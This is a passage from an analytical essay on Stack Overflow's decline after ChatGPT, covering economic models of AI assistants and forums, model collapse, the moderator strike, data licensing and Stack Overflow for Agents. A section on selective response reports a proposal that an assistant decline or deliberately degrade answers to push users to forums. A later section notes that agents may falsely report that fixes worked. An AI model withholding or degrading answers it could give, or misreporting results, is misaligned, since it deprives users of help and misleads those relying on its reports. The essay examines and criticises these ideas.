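| 6 | 42% | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 6.16 | 6 |
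| 7 | 38% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 6.56 | 7 |

Without the assistant, everyone would have used the forum and received 1 in each round. The assistant's strong start keeps users ahead for six rounds, after which their total is 6.16, compared with 6 from the forum alone. After seven rounds their total is 6.56, less than the 7 they would have received from the forum.

The title refers to a 1968 result by Dietrich Braess, who showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's journey longer. In this case, the addition is an assistant that is three times as useful as the forum when it first appears. By the fifth round the forum is the better choice again, but it has lost half its users and is only half as useful as before. Each person who stays with the assistant makes the forum less useful for those who have returned, and has no reason to take that into account.

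The size of the loss depends on how sensitive users' choices are to the value of each option. At a sensitivity of 1, about a third of users keep choosing the assistant even when it is worth almost nothing, so the loss grows in every round. At a sensitivity of 10, nearly everyone is back on the forum by the eighth round, and the total loss stops growing at about 0.63. Perfectly sensitive users lose the most because they never leave the assistant. An empty forum is worth nothing, and even a very old assistant is worth slightly more.

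Retraining reverses the result, and users have a total of about 20.1 after seven rounds if the company retrains the assistant in every round. A company with the costs in this example would choose to retrain at some point, because it needs 60% of users to cover its running costs and, without retraining, falls below that in the fifth round. It makes the most profit over 20 rounds by retraining seven times, starting with rounds 1, 4 and 7, which gives users about 11.2 over the first seven rounds. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that in other cases the most profitable schedule leaves users worse off, particularly when users have no working forum to return to. They suggest that a regulator could limit the time between training rounds.

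Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to Stack Overflow. In the example, a forum that nobody is currently using is worth nothing, whereas people and assistants can still search Stack Overflow's archive. Retraining also always restores the assistant's value to 3, however few people have been posting, as if new information were always available. The paradox therefore arises from a company not updating its assistant, and the model can't show what would happen if there were nothing new to learn from.

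Frequent retraining could also do harm. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that combine what people know. They found that if such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data improves what people learn across a broad range of conditions. Systems trained on one topic or community were safer than a single global one.

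### Sending questions back to forums

A second model, in *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2025), makes the assistant's quality depend on the forum. The assistant starts with no knowledge of a new topic and can learn about it only from questions that people post publicly. A company might gain by having its assistant decline some questions, or answer them less well than it could, so that users take them to the forum.

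Their example lasts ten rounds. A forum answer is always worth 0.5, and the assistant's accuracy is 1 − e^(−0.3D), where D is the amount of forum data gathered so far. If everyone posted on the forum for one round, D would rise by 1. If the assistant answers from the start, it draws users away from the forum before it has much data, and 71% of users choose it in the fifth round. If it does not answer until the fifth round, it has more data by then, and 88% choose it. Over all ten rounds, waiting raises the company's revenue by about 5% and users' welfare by about 8% compared with always answering.

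An assistant's silence can also hurt users. The extra data it produces may make the assistant good enough to attract people while it is still worse than the forum, so more of them get poor answers. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that some strategies raise revenue but lower welfare, and others do the opposite.

A more practical weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the proposal assumes only one assistant exists, so a user who is turned away must go to the forum. In reality, that user can switch to a rival assistant. Every AI company might benefit from a busier forum, but the one that declined questions would lose customers while its competitors shared the new data. The proposal also depends on a working forum, and with so few volunteers watching, Stack Overflow may no longer offer the steady 0.5 of the example. People who need help today may reasonably object to an assistant withholding an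 answer.

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose that an AI company pick questions its model handles badly and offer them to a forum, which publishes the ones it wants. Neither side pays the other. Fono and colleagues worry that volunteers would resent others profiting from their unpaid answers, and that a forum dependent on an AI company's payments might start serving the company's interests.

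One study simulated a year of weekly exchanges between an AI company and a forum, using real questions from five Stack Exchange sites, mostly Stack Overflow. Each week the company could offer 100 questions and the forum could publish up to 50. The study measured a question's value to the company by how poorly the model predicted its opening words, and its value to the forum by how many people had viewed it. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), so the questions that would teach a model most were not particularly likely to interest readers.

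When the AI side offered the questions that were most surprising to its model, it got 38–50% of the benefit it would have had if both sides had shared all their information and chosen together, and the forum got 25–31% of its own. Once the AI side learned to predict which questions the forum would accept, these shares rose to 51–63% for the AI side and 58–70% for the forum. Fono and colleagues consider these percentages underestimates because they compared each side with the joint choice that suited it best.

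At 50 questions a week, the scheme would have added about a fifth to Stack Overflow's total for September 2026. But the simulation tested only the selection of questions, using ones that people had already posted and viewed. It did not test whether volunteers would answer questions from an AI company, or whether the answers would improve a model. An opening that a model predicts badly may also just be badly written. And a question taken from a private conversation could reveal something about the person who asked it.

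### Models trained on AI-written text

If people publish what assistants write, later models will train on it. Over several generations, this training causes model collapse, in which models lose first rare material and then general accuracy. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) examines the effect on people who can do the work themselves, use AI or do nothing.

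In their model, people work in pairs and split the value of each contribution evenly. In one example, doing the work personally takes 2 units of effort, using AI takes 1.5, and a human contribution is worth 4.5. An AI contribution is also worth 4.5 when almost no one uses AI, but only 2.5 when everyone does. People keep switching to AI until half use it, at which point an AI contribution is worth 3.5. Someone who uses AI then saves 0.5 in effort but loses 0.5 from their half of the drop in value, so they are indifferent between the two options. Their partner also loses 0.5 but saves no effort. Average welfare falls to 2.25, from 2.5 before AI.

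Baumann and colleagues prove that welfare always falls in cases like this, where people would have done the work without AI and some still do it that way. If widespread use lowered quality by only 0.4 instead of 2, everyone would use AI and welfare would rise to 2.6. Welfare also rises for work that people would not have done without AI, even if quality drops a good deal. Their example is writing documentation for code.

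The gloomy result follows from two assumptions, that AI output is never better than human work and that it gets worse as more people use AI. Baumann and colleagues conclude that a lasting mixture of human and AI work is a sign of harm, but in programming it could equally mean that each is better at different tasks. AI developers can also leave AI-written text out of their training data if they can identify it, and the paper recommends reliable labelling, among other policies.

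Experiments suggest that simple measures, such as adding fresh human text or keeping old training data, can limit model collapse. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) trained ten generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. With no fresh human text, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts human writing) rose from 47 to 102, and the training text kept only 59% of the rare words. Perplexity levelled off at 68 with 10% fresh text in each generation, and at 52 with 50%. In a similar experiment with a simpler model, keeping all the old training data prevented any loss of rare words.

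Stack Overflow's archive can protect models in the same way, because developers can keep an old explanation of loops in the training data for a new model. But Le distinguishes this kind of loss from another that old text cannot prevent, which occurs when the world changes and even a perfect copy of an old answer becomes wrong. In tests on invented facts that changed at a set rate, models gave more outdated answers when the rate was higher, and models that inherited their predecessors' parameters gave more of them than models that did not.

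Someone therefore has to keep finding out what is currently true, and Le asks who will bear that burden. The argument draws on a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers that compared learning for oneself with copying others. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, and the effort of finding it oneself reduces that value by 2. People will ask the AI model instead as long as it is right more than 80% of the time. As more people do so, fewer supply up-to-date facts, and the AI model's reliability drops until it reaches 80%. Everyone then gets 8 on average, the same as before the AI model existed.

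People who copy an answer, test it and solve the problem themselves only if it fails can end up better off than people who always solve problems themselves. This holds when testing takes little effort, as it often does for code.

### Whether the training data ran out

The idea that AI would destroy its own source of knowledge was popular in the first years after ChatGPT's release, with good reason. According to Wachs and colleagues, Stack Exchange supplied about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used public collection of training data. The magazine Prospect quoted a forecast that developers would almost surely exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2027.

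*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) presents an early model of how an AI assistant affects a forum like Stack Overflow. In the model, volunteers want questions to be answered, but each would prefer that someone else answer them. If an assistant handles the easy questions, those that reach the forum are harder, and a volunteer who sees one knows that the next person is less likely to answer it. Waiting becomes less attractive, so volunteers take on harder questions than before. Gans concludes that the range of answered questions grows.

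The number of human answers can still fall. Suppose that volunteers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that without AI they answer whenever the cost is below 0.18. If AI answers every question with a cost below 0.10, the volunteers' limit can rise to 0.24 under the same equation. They then answer harder questions but fewer of them, because the range of costs they cover narrows from 0.18 to 0.14. This example assumes a shared benefit of 1, a fixed net cost of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, all invented values.

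The number of hard questions on Stack Overflow also fell, even though their share rose. Gans's model allows for this, because if an assistant can answer everything the volunteers would have answered, people stop writing new answers and no askers are left unhappy. But the model assumes that users can tell whether an AI answer is good and that the forum stays open. Gans notes that an advertising-funded site could lose too much revenue to survive, and that volunteers may stop if fewer people are there to reward them or if they dislike supplying AI companies with answers. Paying volunteers would help less than one might expect, because each would know that the money was attracting others and could leave the work to them.

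Coding assistants kept improving even as new questions on Stack Overflow fell by 99%. Their developers had other training data, including documentation and open source code, which describe what a library does whether or not anyone has asked about it. Running programs provides another source. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable outcomes the dominant method for training coding agents. The model uses tools to work on a task until tests or graders accept the result, and training then makes whatever succeeded more likely. This requires tasks and a way to grade the results, but nobody has to write the answers.

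Private conversations can also help improve AI models. When a user replies that the code still crashes, the previous answer was probably wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) used such follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, to make models better at following instructions without separate human ratings. A user who might once have posted a correction on a public page now gives much the same information to an AI company.

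This record refutes the strong prediction that coding assistants would soon stagnate or get worse without a steady supply of new forum posts. It also removes much of the case for selective answering. If an assistant learns as much from a question it answers as from one posted on a forum, a company gains nothing by turning users away. The paradox still holds, but it causes harm only when a company rarely updates its assistant, and competition has so far pushed companies to release new models often.

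Forum posts may have been important despite this record. Models can still learn from posts written before the decline, and nobody knows how good today's assistants would be if programmers had kept posting 100,000 questions a month.

### New software and access for outsiders

It is unclear which facts about new software an assistant can learn without forums. Models can often use source code or error messages to work out how a function has changed, but not to find a fault that appears only on certain hardware after weeks of use. An AI company might notice such a fault if enough customers described it in private conversations with its assistant and the company looked for the pattern. The software's maintainers, who could fix the fault, would not see those conversations.

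Vincent and Pham, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, argue that knowledge has been moving from a public good to a "subsidized club good", which many people can use cheaply but its owner can restrict. Programmers who use coding agents still help one another, because a fix from one person's session may improve the model that everyone uses next year. They may be producing more useful knowledge than before, since most of Stack Overflow's readers never posted, while almost everyone who uses a coding agent creates a record of a problem and an attempt to solve it.

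The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the companies, any of which could raise its prices, stop serving individuals or withdraw a model. A government can also force a withdrawal, as happened with Fable 5. Models that anyone can download reduce this risk because nobody can take back the copies. But they do not come with the conversations that trained them, so readers cannot search those conversations for a particular fault, see who reported it or correct a mistaken fix.

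Researchers outside AI companies have some data of this kind. Besides WildChat, they can use SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes using SWE-Chat to build simulated users, which helped generate training conversations for other models. But such collections contain only what someone gathered and released, while an AI company can learn from new sessions every day, except those of users who have opted out.

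Vincent and Pham want users to be able to export and share their own sessions, either because the law requires it or because companies allow it. Coding agents often leave a copy on the user's machine, so this is technically easy. But it would not by itself recreate a forum, because a raw session may run to hundreds of steps and contain passwords or an employer's code. Before a stranger could use it, someone would have to cut it down to the problem and the fix, which askers and volunteers did unpaid on Stack Overflow.

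## What Stack Overflow and its volunteers did

On 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned answers written with it. They gave accuracy as their reason, as Liu explains in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026). ChatGPT's answers read well but were often wrong, and they arrived faster than volunteers could check them. Stack Overflow called the ban temporary and promised a final decision after consulting its users, according to Tech Newsday's *Stack Overflow temporarily suspend responses from OpenAI’s ChatGPT chatbot* (2022).

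The grading study by Kabir and colleagues later found that labelling each of ChatGPT's answers took about 25 minutes, which supported the moderators' reasoning. Volunteers don't check every sentence, but even at five minutes an answer, one person pasting in an answer every minute would keep five volunteers busy. According to the contributors Wu and colleagues studied, many newcomers posted AI answers with little checking because the points system let them gain reputation quickly.

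The announcement of the ban received a net 5,249 upvotes, which Scholtz and colleagues call a record for the network's policy forum. Moderators of many other Stack Exchange sites announced similar rules over the following weeks. The ban was still in force in July 2026. At that time, Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) covered all generative AI and forbade people even to use it to reword their own answers.

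### The strike of 2023

On 29 May 2023 the company privately asked moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of posting AI-written text, and the next day it published a policy that conflicted with the private version. Scholtz and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the ban on AI answers. Liu describes it as an instruction to stop relying on AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. Liu's description fits better, because the ban remained but moderators lost an important way of enforcing it.

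Detectors can easily lead to false accusations when most answers are human. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI wrote 50 of 1,000 new answers and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the human ones. It would flag 45 AI answers and about 48 human ones, so more than half of the flagged answers would be human. Moderators replied that they relied mainly on their own judgement of an answer's quality. That may have reduced mistakes, but measuring the error rate would require knowing which suspended users had really used AI.

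On 1 June, moderators began organising a strike through a private chat server, and they made it public on 5 June. According to Scholtz and colleagues, 125 moderators signed a letter saying they would stop closing posts and handling flags, which are users' reports of problem posts. They elected representatives to negotiate with the company, and other users joined by no longer asking, answering or voting. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that smaller sites could cope for five days without moderators, but Stack Overflow's review queues would fill up immediately.

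The strikers had grievances that predated ChatGPT. In 2019 the company removed a well-known moderator without warning, and several others resigned in protest. One former moderator told Wu and colleagues that the same dispute over AI would probably not have caused a strike in 2015, when people still trusted the company.

The company had also paused its data dump, a free copy of the network's posts that anyone could download. Wu and colleagues date that decision to March 2023, around the time the company announced plans to charge for its programming interface, which other software uses to retrieve posts. Volunteers had used the dumps to make offline copies for people without internet access, such as prisoners and researchers in Antarctica. One interviewee said many contributors accepted charging commercial users, but not cutting off researchers and the public. Publication later resumed, since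 Liu used a dump dated April 2024.

The strike ended in August 2023 with an agreement that, according to Wu and colleagues, gave volunteers a larger role in running the network. The company accepted that it needed to consult them regularly. During the strike, one moderator had proposed giving moderators at least seven business days to review any network-wide policy before it took effect. Such consultation lets volunteers object to a decision but not block it.

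Some volunteers were still unhappy months later. In *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024), one of the site's 27 elected moderators complained that the company kept announcing poorly planned features while ignoring users' longstanding requests. Others moved to Codidact, a volunteer-run alternative that former Stack Exchange users began building after the 2019 dispute. It gave contributors more say, but its volunteers struggled to coordinate across time zones, and it remained small. One Codidact volunteer told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

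### Whether the bans kept AI text out

Liu looked for signs of AI writing in 3.8 million answers posted on 170 other Stack Exchange sites between January 2019 and March 2024, counting uses of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". From the second quarter of 2023, these words appeared about 14% more often than expected from the trend of the previous four years. Liu compared them with 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common. The largest increase for any of these lists was only about 7%, so a general drift in vocabulary is an unlikely explanation.

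The 14% is the increase in use of the 56 words, not the share of answers that AI wrote. In 2021 and 2022, about 5.6% of answers contained at least one of the words. A 14% increase would raise that to about 6.4%, less than one extra answer in a hundred. The measure misses AI-written answers that contain none of the words, and it includes answers by people who picked up "crucial" from reading ChatGPT.

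The increase varied greatly between sites. Liu ranked the sites by how often answers posted before ChatGPT's release were edited within 30 days. The words rose by about 29% relative to the comparison lists on the least edited third of sites, and did not rise on the most edited third. Many of the largest increases were on small product and technology sites, such as those for the online-shop software Magento and the cryptocurrency Monero.

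The rise was smaller on sites where authors often edited their own answers. This is probably not because careful editors kept AI text out, since edits by other people made little further difference. The same pattern appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so editors had not simply removed the telltale words. Authors who revise their own work may have less use for generated text, or small support sites may be more willing to accept it. Liu had expected the amount of program code to explain the differences between sites, but found the link with self-editing after comparing 15 site characteristics. The link held when Liu repeatedly split the sites into random halves, but it still needs testing on other platforms.

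None of this shows whether bans worked. A test would have to compare sites with a ban to similar sites without one, and Liu has no record of which sites adopted a rule or when. The words may have become more common on a site despite its ban, but their use might have increased further without one. Moderators could also delete suspected AI answers, so the downloaded archive leaves out some of the text they caught. Liu excluded Stack Overflow because it is so large that it would have dominated the results.

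*Unraveling the Impact*, by Borwankar, Khern-am-nuai and colleagues, studied how Stack Overflow's AI ban affected the site, using a Reddit programming community for comparison. After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive compared with those on Reddit, and they received more upvotes. People posted fewer questions and answers, and there seemed to be fewer first-time contributors. The researchers think contributors tried harder to show their knowledge when they could not use AI, and an experiment with 440 participants supported this.

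As in studies of ChatGPT's release, the effects of Stack Overflow's ban are hard to separate from those of ChatGPT itself. AI text that moderators missed could also have produced some of the change, because ChatGPT's answers in Kabir's tests were longer and more positive than human ones. Borwankar and colleagues checked their findings against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, which began at a different time. But Italy's ban blocked access to ChatGPT, whereas Stack Overflow's only forbids posting its output.

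### Selling access to the archive

The Dutch company Prosus bought Stack Overflow in 2021 for $1.8 billion, according to ITPro. In April 2023, before the strike, chief executive Prashanth Chandrasekar wrote that the company wanted AI models that would reward contributors and keep the knowledge base "open and growing". In May 2024, nine months after the strike ended, Stack Overflow announced a partnership with OpenAI.

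Under the deal, OpenAI received the site's public posts through OverflowAPI, a subscription service that gives AI companies continuous access for training and adjusting their models. Stack Overflow could use OpenAI's models in its own products, and said that ChatGPT would show knowledge from the site with credit to its source. The company made a similar agreement with Google. Scholtz and colleagues recorded how users of the policy forum voted on these and two other announcements:

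| Announcement | Views | Net votes | Net downvotes per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI partnership | 56,117 | −1,065 | 19 |
| Google partnership | 25,520 | −459 | 18 |
| ChatGPT API integration | 23,820 | −216 | 9 |
| 2025 Developer Survey | 13,306 | −131 | 10 |

The OpenAI announcement had by far the worst score, but it also had more than twice as many views as the Google one. Relative to views, the two partnerships were about equally unpopular.

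Some contributors protested by deleting their answers or replacing them with gibberish, and moderators restored many posts. Werdmuller (2024), in *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*, reported that the site had banned users for deleting answers to keep them out of ChatGPT's training data. Deletion was unlikely to keep them out, because the old posts were already in the public data dumps. Volunteers who worried about losing access to the archive had helped spread copies.

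The complaints that Scholtz and colleagues collected were mainly about credit, payment and consent. One user wrote, "We are literally curating Google's data set for free", in a comment with a net score of 107. Nearly all the reactions about credit and payment were negative. The detailed analysis of what angered committed contributors covered 81 posts by users with more than 1,000 reputation points. Because these users had chosen to respond, the analysis can't be used to estimate how many contributors were angry.

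The site's licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, allows anyone to reuse a post if they credit the author and share adapted versions on the same terms. A reader can follow these rules when copying one answer, but a model trained on millions of posts usually cannot identify which of them shaped a sentence. An assistant that retrieves a page can link to it, but this credits only the page's authors, not everyone whose work was used to train the model. Scholtz and colleagues recommend letting contributors opt out of having their posts used for training, though this would not remove posts from copies that other people already hold.

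Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) lists licensing as one of the company's three main lines of business, alongside advertising and Stack Internal, a private knowledge base for companies. Employees and their AI tools can use Stack Internal to search their company's own information, and specialists can check that information. Chandrasekar told ITPro that engineering teams at more than 25,000 organisations use Stack Internal, and named Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft as data partners. The number of organisations does not show how much they pay or whether the business makes a profit.

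The public site also has AI Assist, which answers questions with links to its sources. The ban applies only to what users post, so the company can now offer AI answers on a site where volunteers may not. This makes sense if readers can see that a machine wrote the reply and can check the linked posts. A volunteer who pastes in the same text presents it as a person's answer, and other volunteers have to check it.

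### A site where AI agents post

In June 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) announced a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents. It argued that coding agents waste time and money because each has to rediscover fixes that others have already found. The new service is meant to let them share those fixes in four steps:

1. An agent searches the collection before trying to solve a problem itself.
2. If it finds no answer but solves the problem, it drafts a post and shows it to the person in charge of it.
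3. Other agents and developers try the published solution and report what happened.
4. Their votes, replies and reports accumulate beside the post, so that later users can judge whether it fits their case.

A post can be a question, a "TIL" (short for "today I learned") describing a fault and its fix, or a "blueprint" describing a design that works for many similar systems. For example, an agent that discovered the change to Seaborn's smoothing argument could write a TIL about it. According to the show notes for PHP Architect's *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, published in December 2026, agents use TILs and blueprints more than questions and answers. This is probably because an agent in the middle of a task can't usually wait for a stranger to reply.

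Contributors also earn reputation differently, by checking other people's posts instead of writing their own. *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, a developer's blog post, explains that an agent reports whether a solution worked as written, worked with changes or did not work. These reports count for more than votes and are potentially better evidence, because voting requires no testing.

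But an agent can be wrong about whether a fix worked. An agent that tried the old Seaborn argument and checked only whether a chart appeared would report success. If twenty agents made the same check, their reports would make a bad fix look reliable. Each agent is linked to a person's Stack Overflow reputation, which gives that person a reason to check its drafts, but this adds no protection if the person approves every draft without reading it.

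Volunteers disliked the idea. Soon after the launch, the announcement on the policy forum had a score of −48 and twelve replies, all critical, according to *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*. In the most popular reply, a user asked how the company would make money from machines that do not look at advertisements. In another, a user pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms of service forbade AI agents to use it. Users also objected that posts on the new service do not carry the open licence that covers the original site.

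The blog's author, who uses coding agents every day, thinks the volunteers are too quick to dismiss the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had recently spent fifteen minutes on a database connection fault that a GitHub discussion had resolved three weeks earlier. This example supports a more limited case for the service than the author suggests, because the fix was already public and a better web search might have saved the time. A shared collection would help more when a fix is recorded only in someone's private session.

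Stack Overflow also has competition. Mozilla's AI company proposed a shared store of agents' experience in March 2026, and in June it launched *cq exchange*, which has private areas for organisations and a public one. AI companies can also build such stores into their own agents, and they can see whether a fix passed the tests in a user's project, which is stronger evidence than an agent's own report.

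### Whether the public archive can keep growing

On 29 October 2026 the company responded to predictions of its end with a post called "The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated". In the extract that Slashdot published, the company argues that the public site is only one part of its business, and that the archive still helps train models and makes AI tools more reliable. It also says that developers report asking more advanced questions. Advanced questions did become a larger share of the total, but Han and colleagues' data suggest that their number fell steeply too.

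The critics ITPro interviewed mostly discussed the website. Vincent Schmalbach, a freelance developer who used to visit Stack Overflow ten times a day, now reads Google's AI summaries or goes to GitHub, and said he wouldn't notice if the site disappeared. Behnam Bastani, who runs an AI company, said engineers now use it mainly for obscure low-level faults, and he expects it to last as an archive of answers that people have checked. The company and its critics could both be right, since the business can survive on other products while the public site receives very few questions.

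At its September 2026 rate, the site would gain about 11,600 questions a year, or 0.05% of the 24 million it already has. At its November 2022 rate, it would have gained more than 5%. An AI company can already get most of the older posts from the data dumps, so new posts are one of the main benefits of continuing to subscribe. A few thousand reports of new faults could still be worth paying for, but only if volunteers keep writing them.

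Licensing the archive gives volunteers little reason to contribute answers. They may get an upvote, a comment or a correction when someone reads their answer on the site, but they usually get nothing when an AI assistant passes on the same information, and the reader then has one less reason to visit. The company earns money from the archive in both cases, but only a visit helps sustain the exchange that produced it. Stack Internal does not supply new public answers either, because what employees write there stays inside their company.

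Selling access could still help the archive if the company spent some of the income on it. A former community manager told Wu and colleagues that the company had failed to improve volunteers' tools as the network grew. In *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023), another former participant argued that volunteers' work has value whether or not anyone can make money from it. The company may be slow to pay for such work when it mostly benefits readers who never see an advertisement or buy a subscription.

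AI agents may be a more promising source of new material, because they can write up a fix at the end of a task without needing votes or thanks. Stack Overflow has a commercial reason to collect these posts. It told AI developers in its announcement that records of real failures and their fixes are the hardest data to produce artificially. The archive could grow quickly even if few people visited it.

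But it would be less public than the old one. Anyone can copy Stack Overflow's human answers and republish them with credit, which is why volunteers could protect them when the company paused the dumps. Without an open licence, outsiders would have no right to do the same with the agents' posts if the company raised its prices or closed the service. Wu and colleagues recommend that platforms make binding commitments to their contributors and that communities prepare alternatives before they need them. An open licence and regular public copies would largely meet both recommendations for Stack Overflow for Agents.
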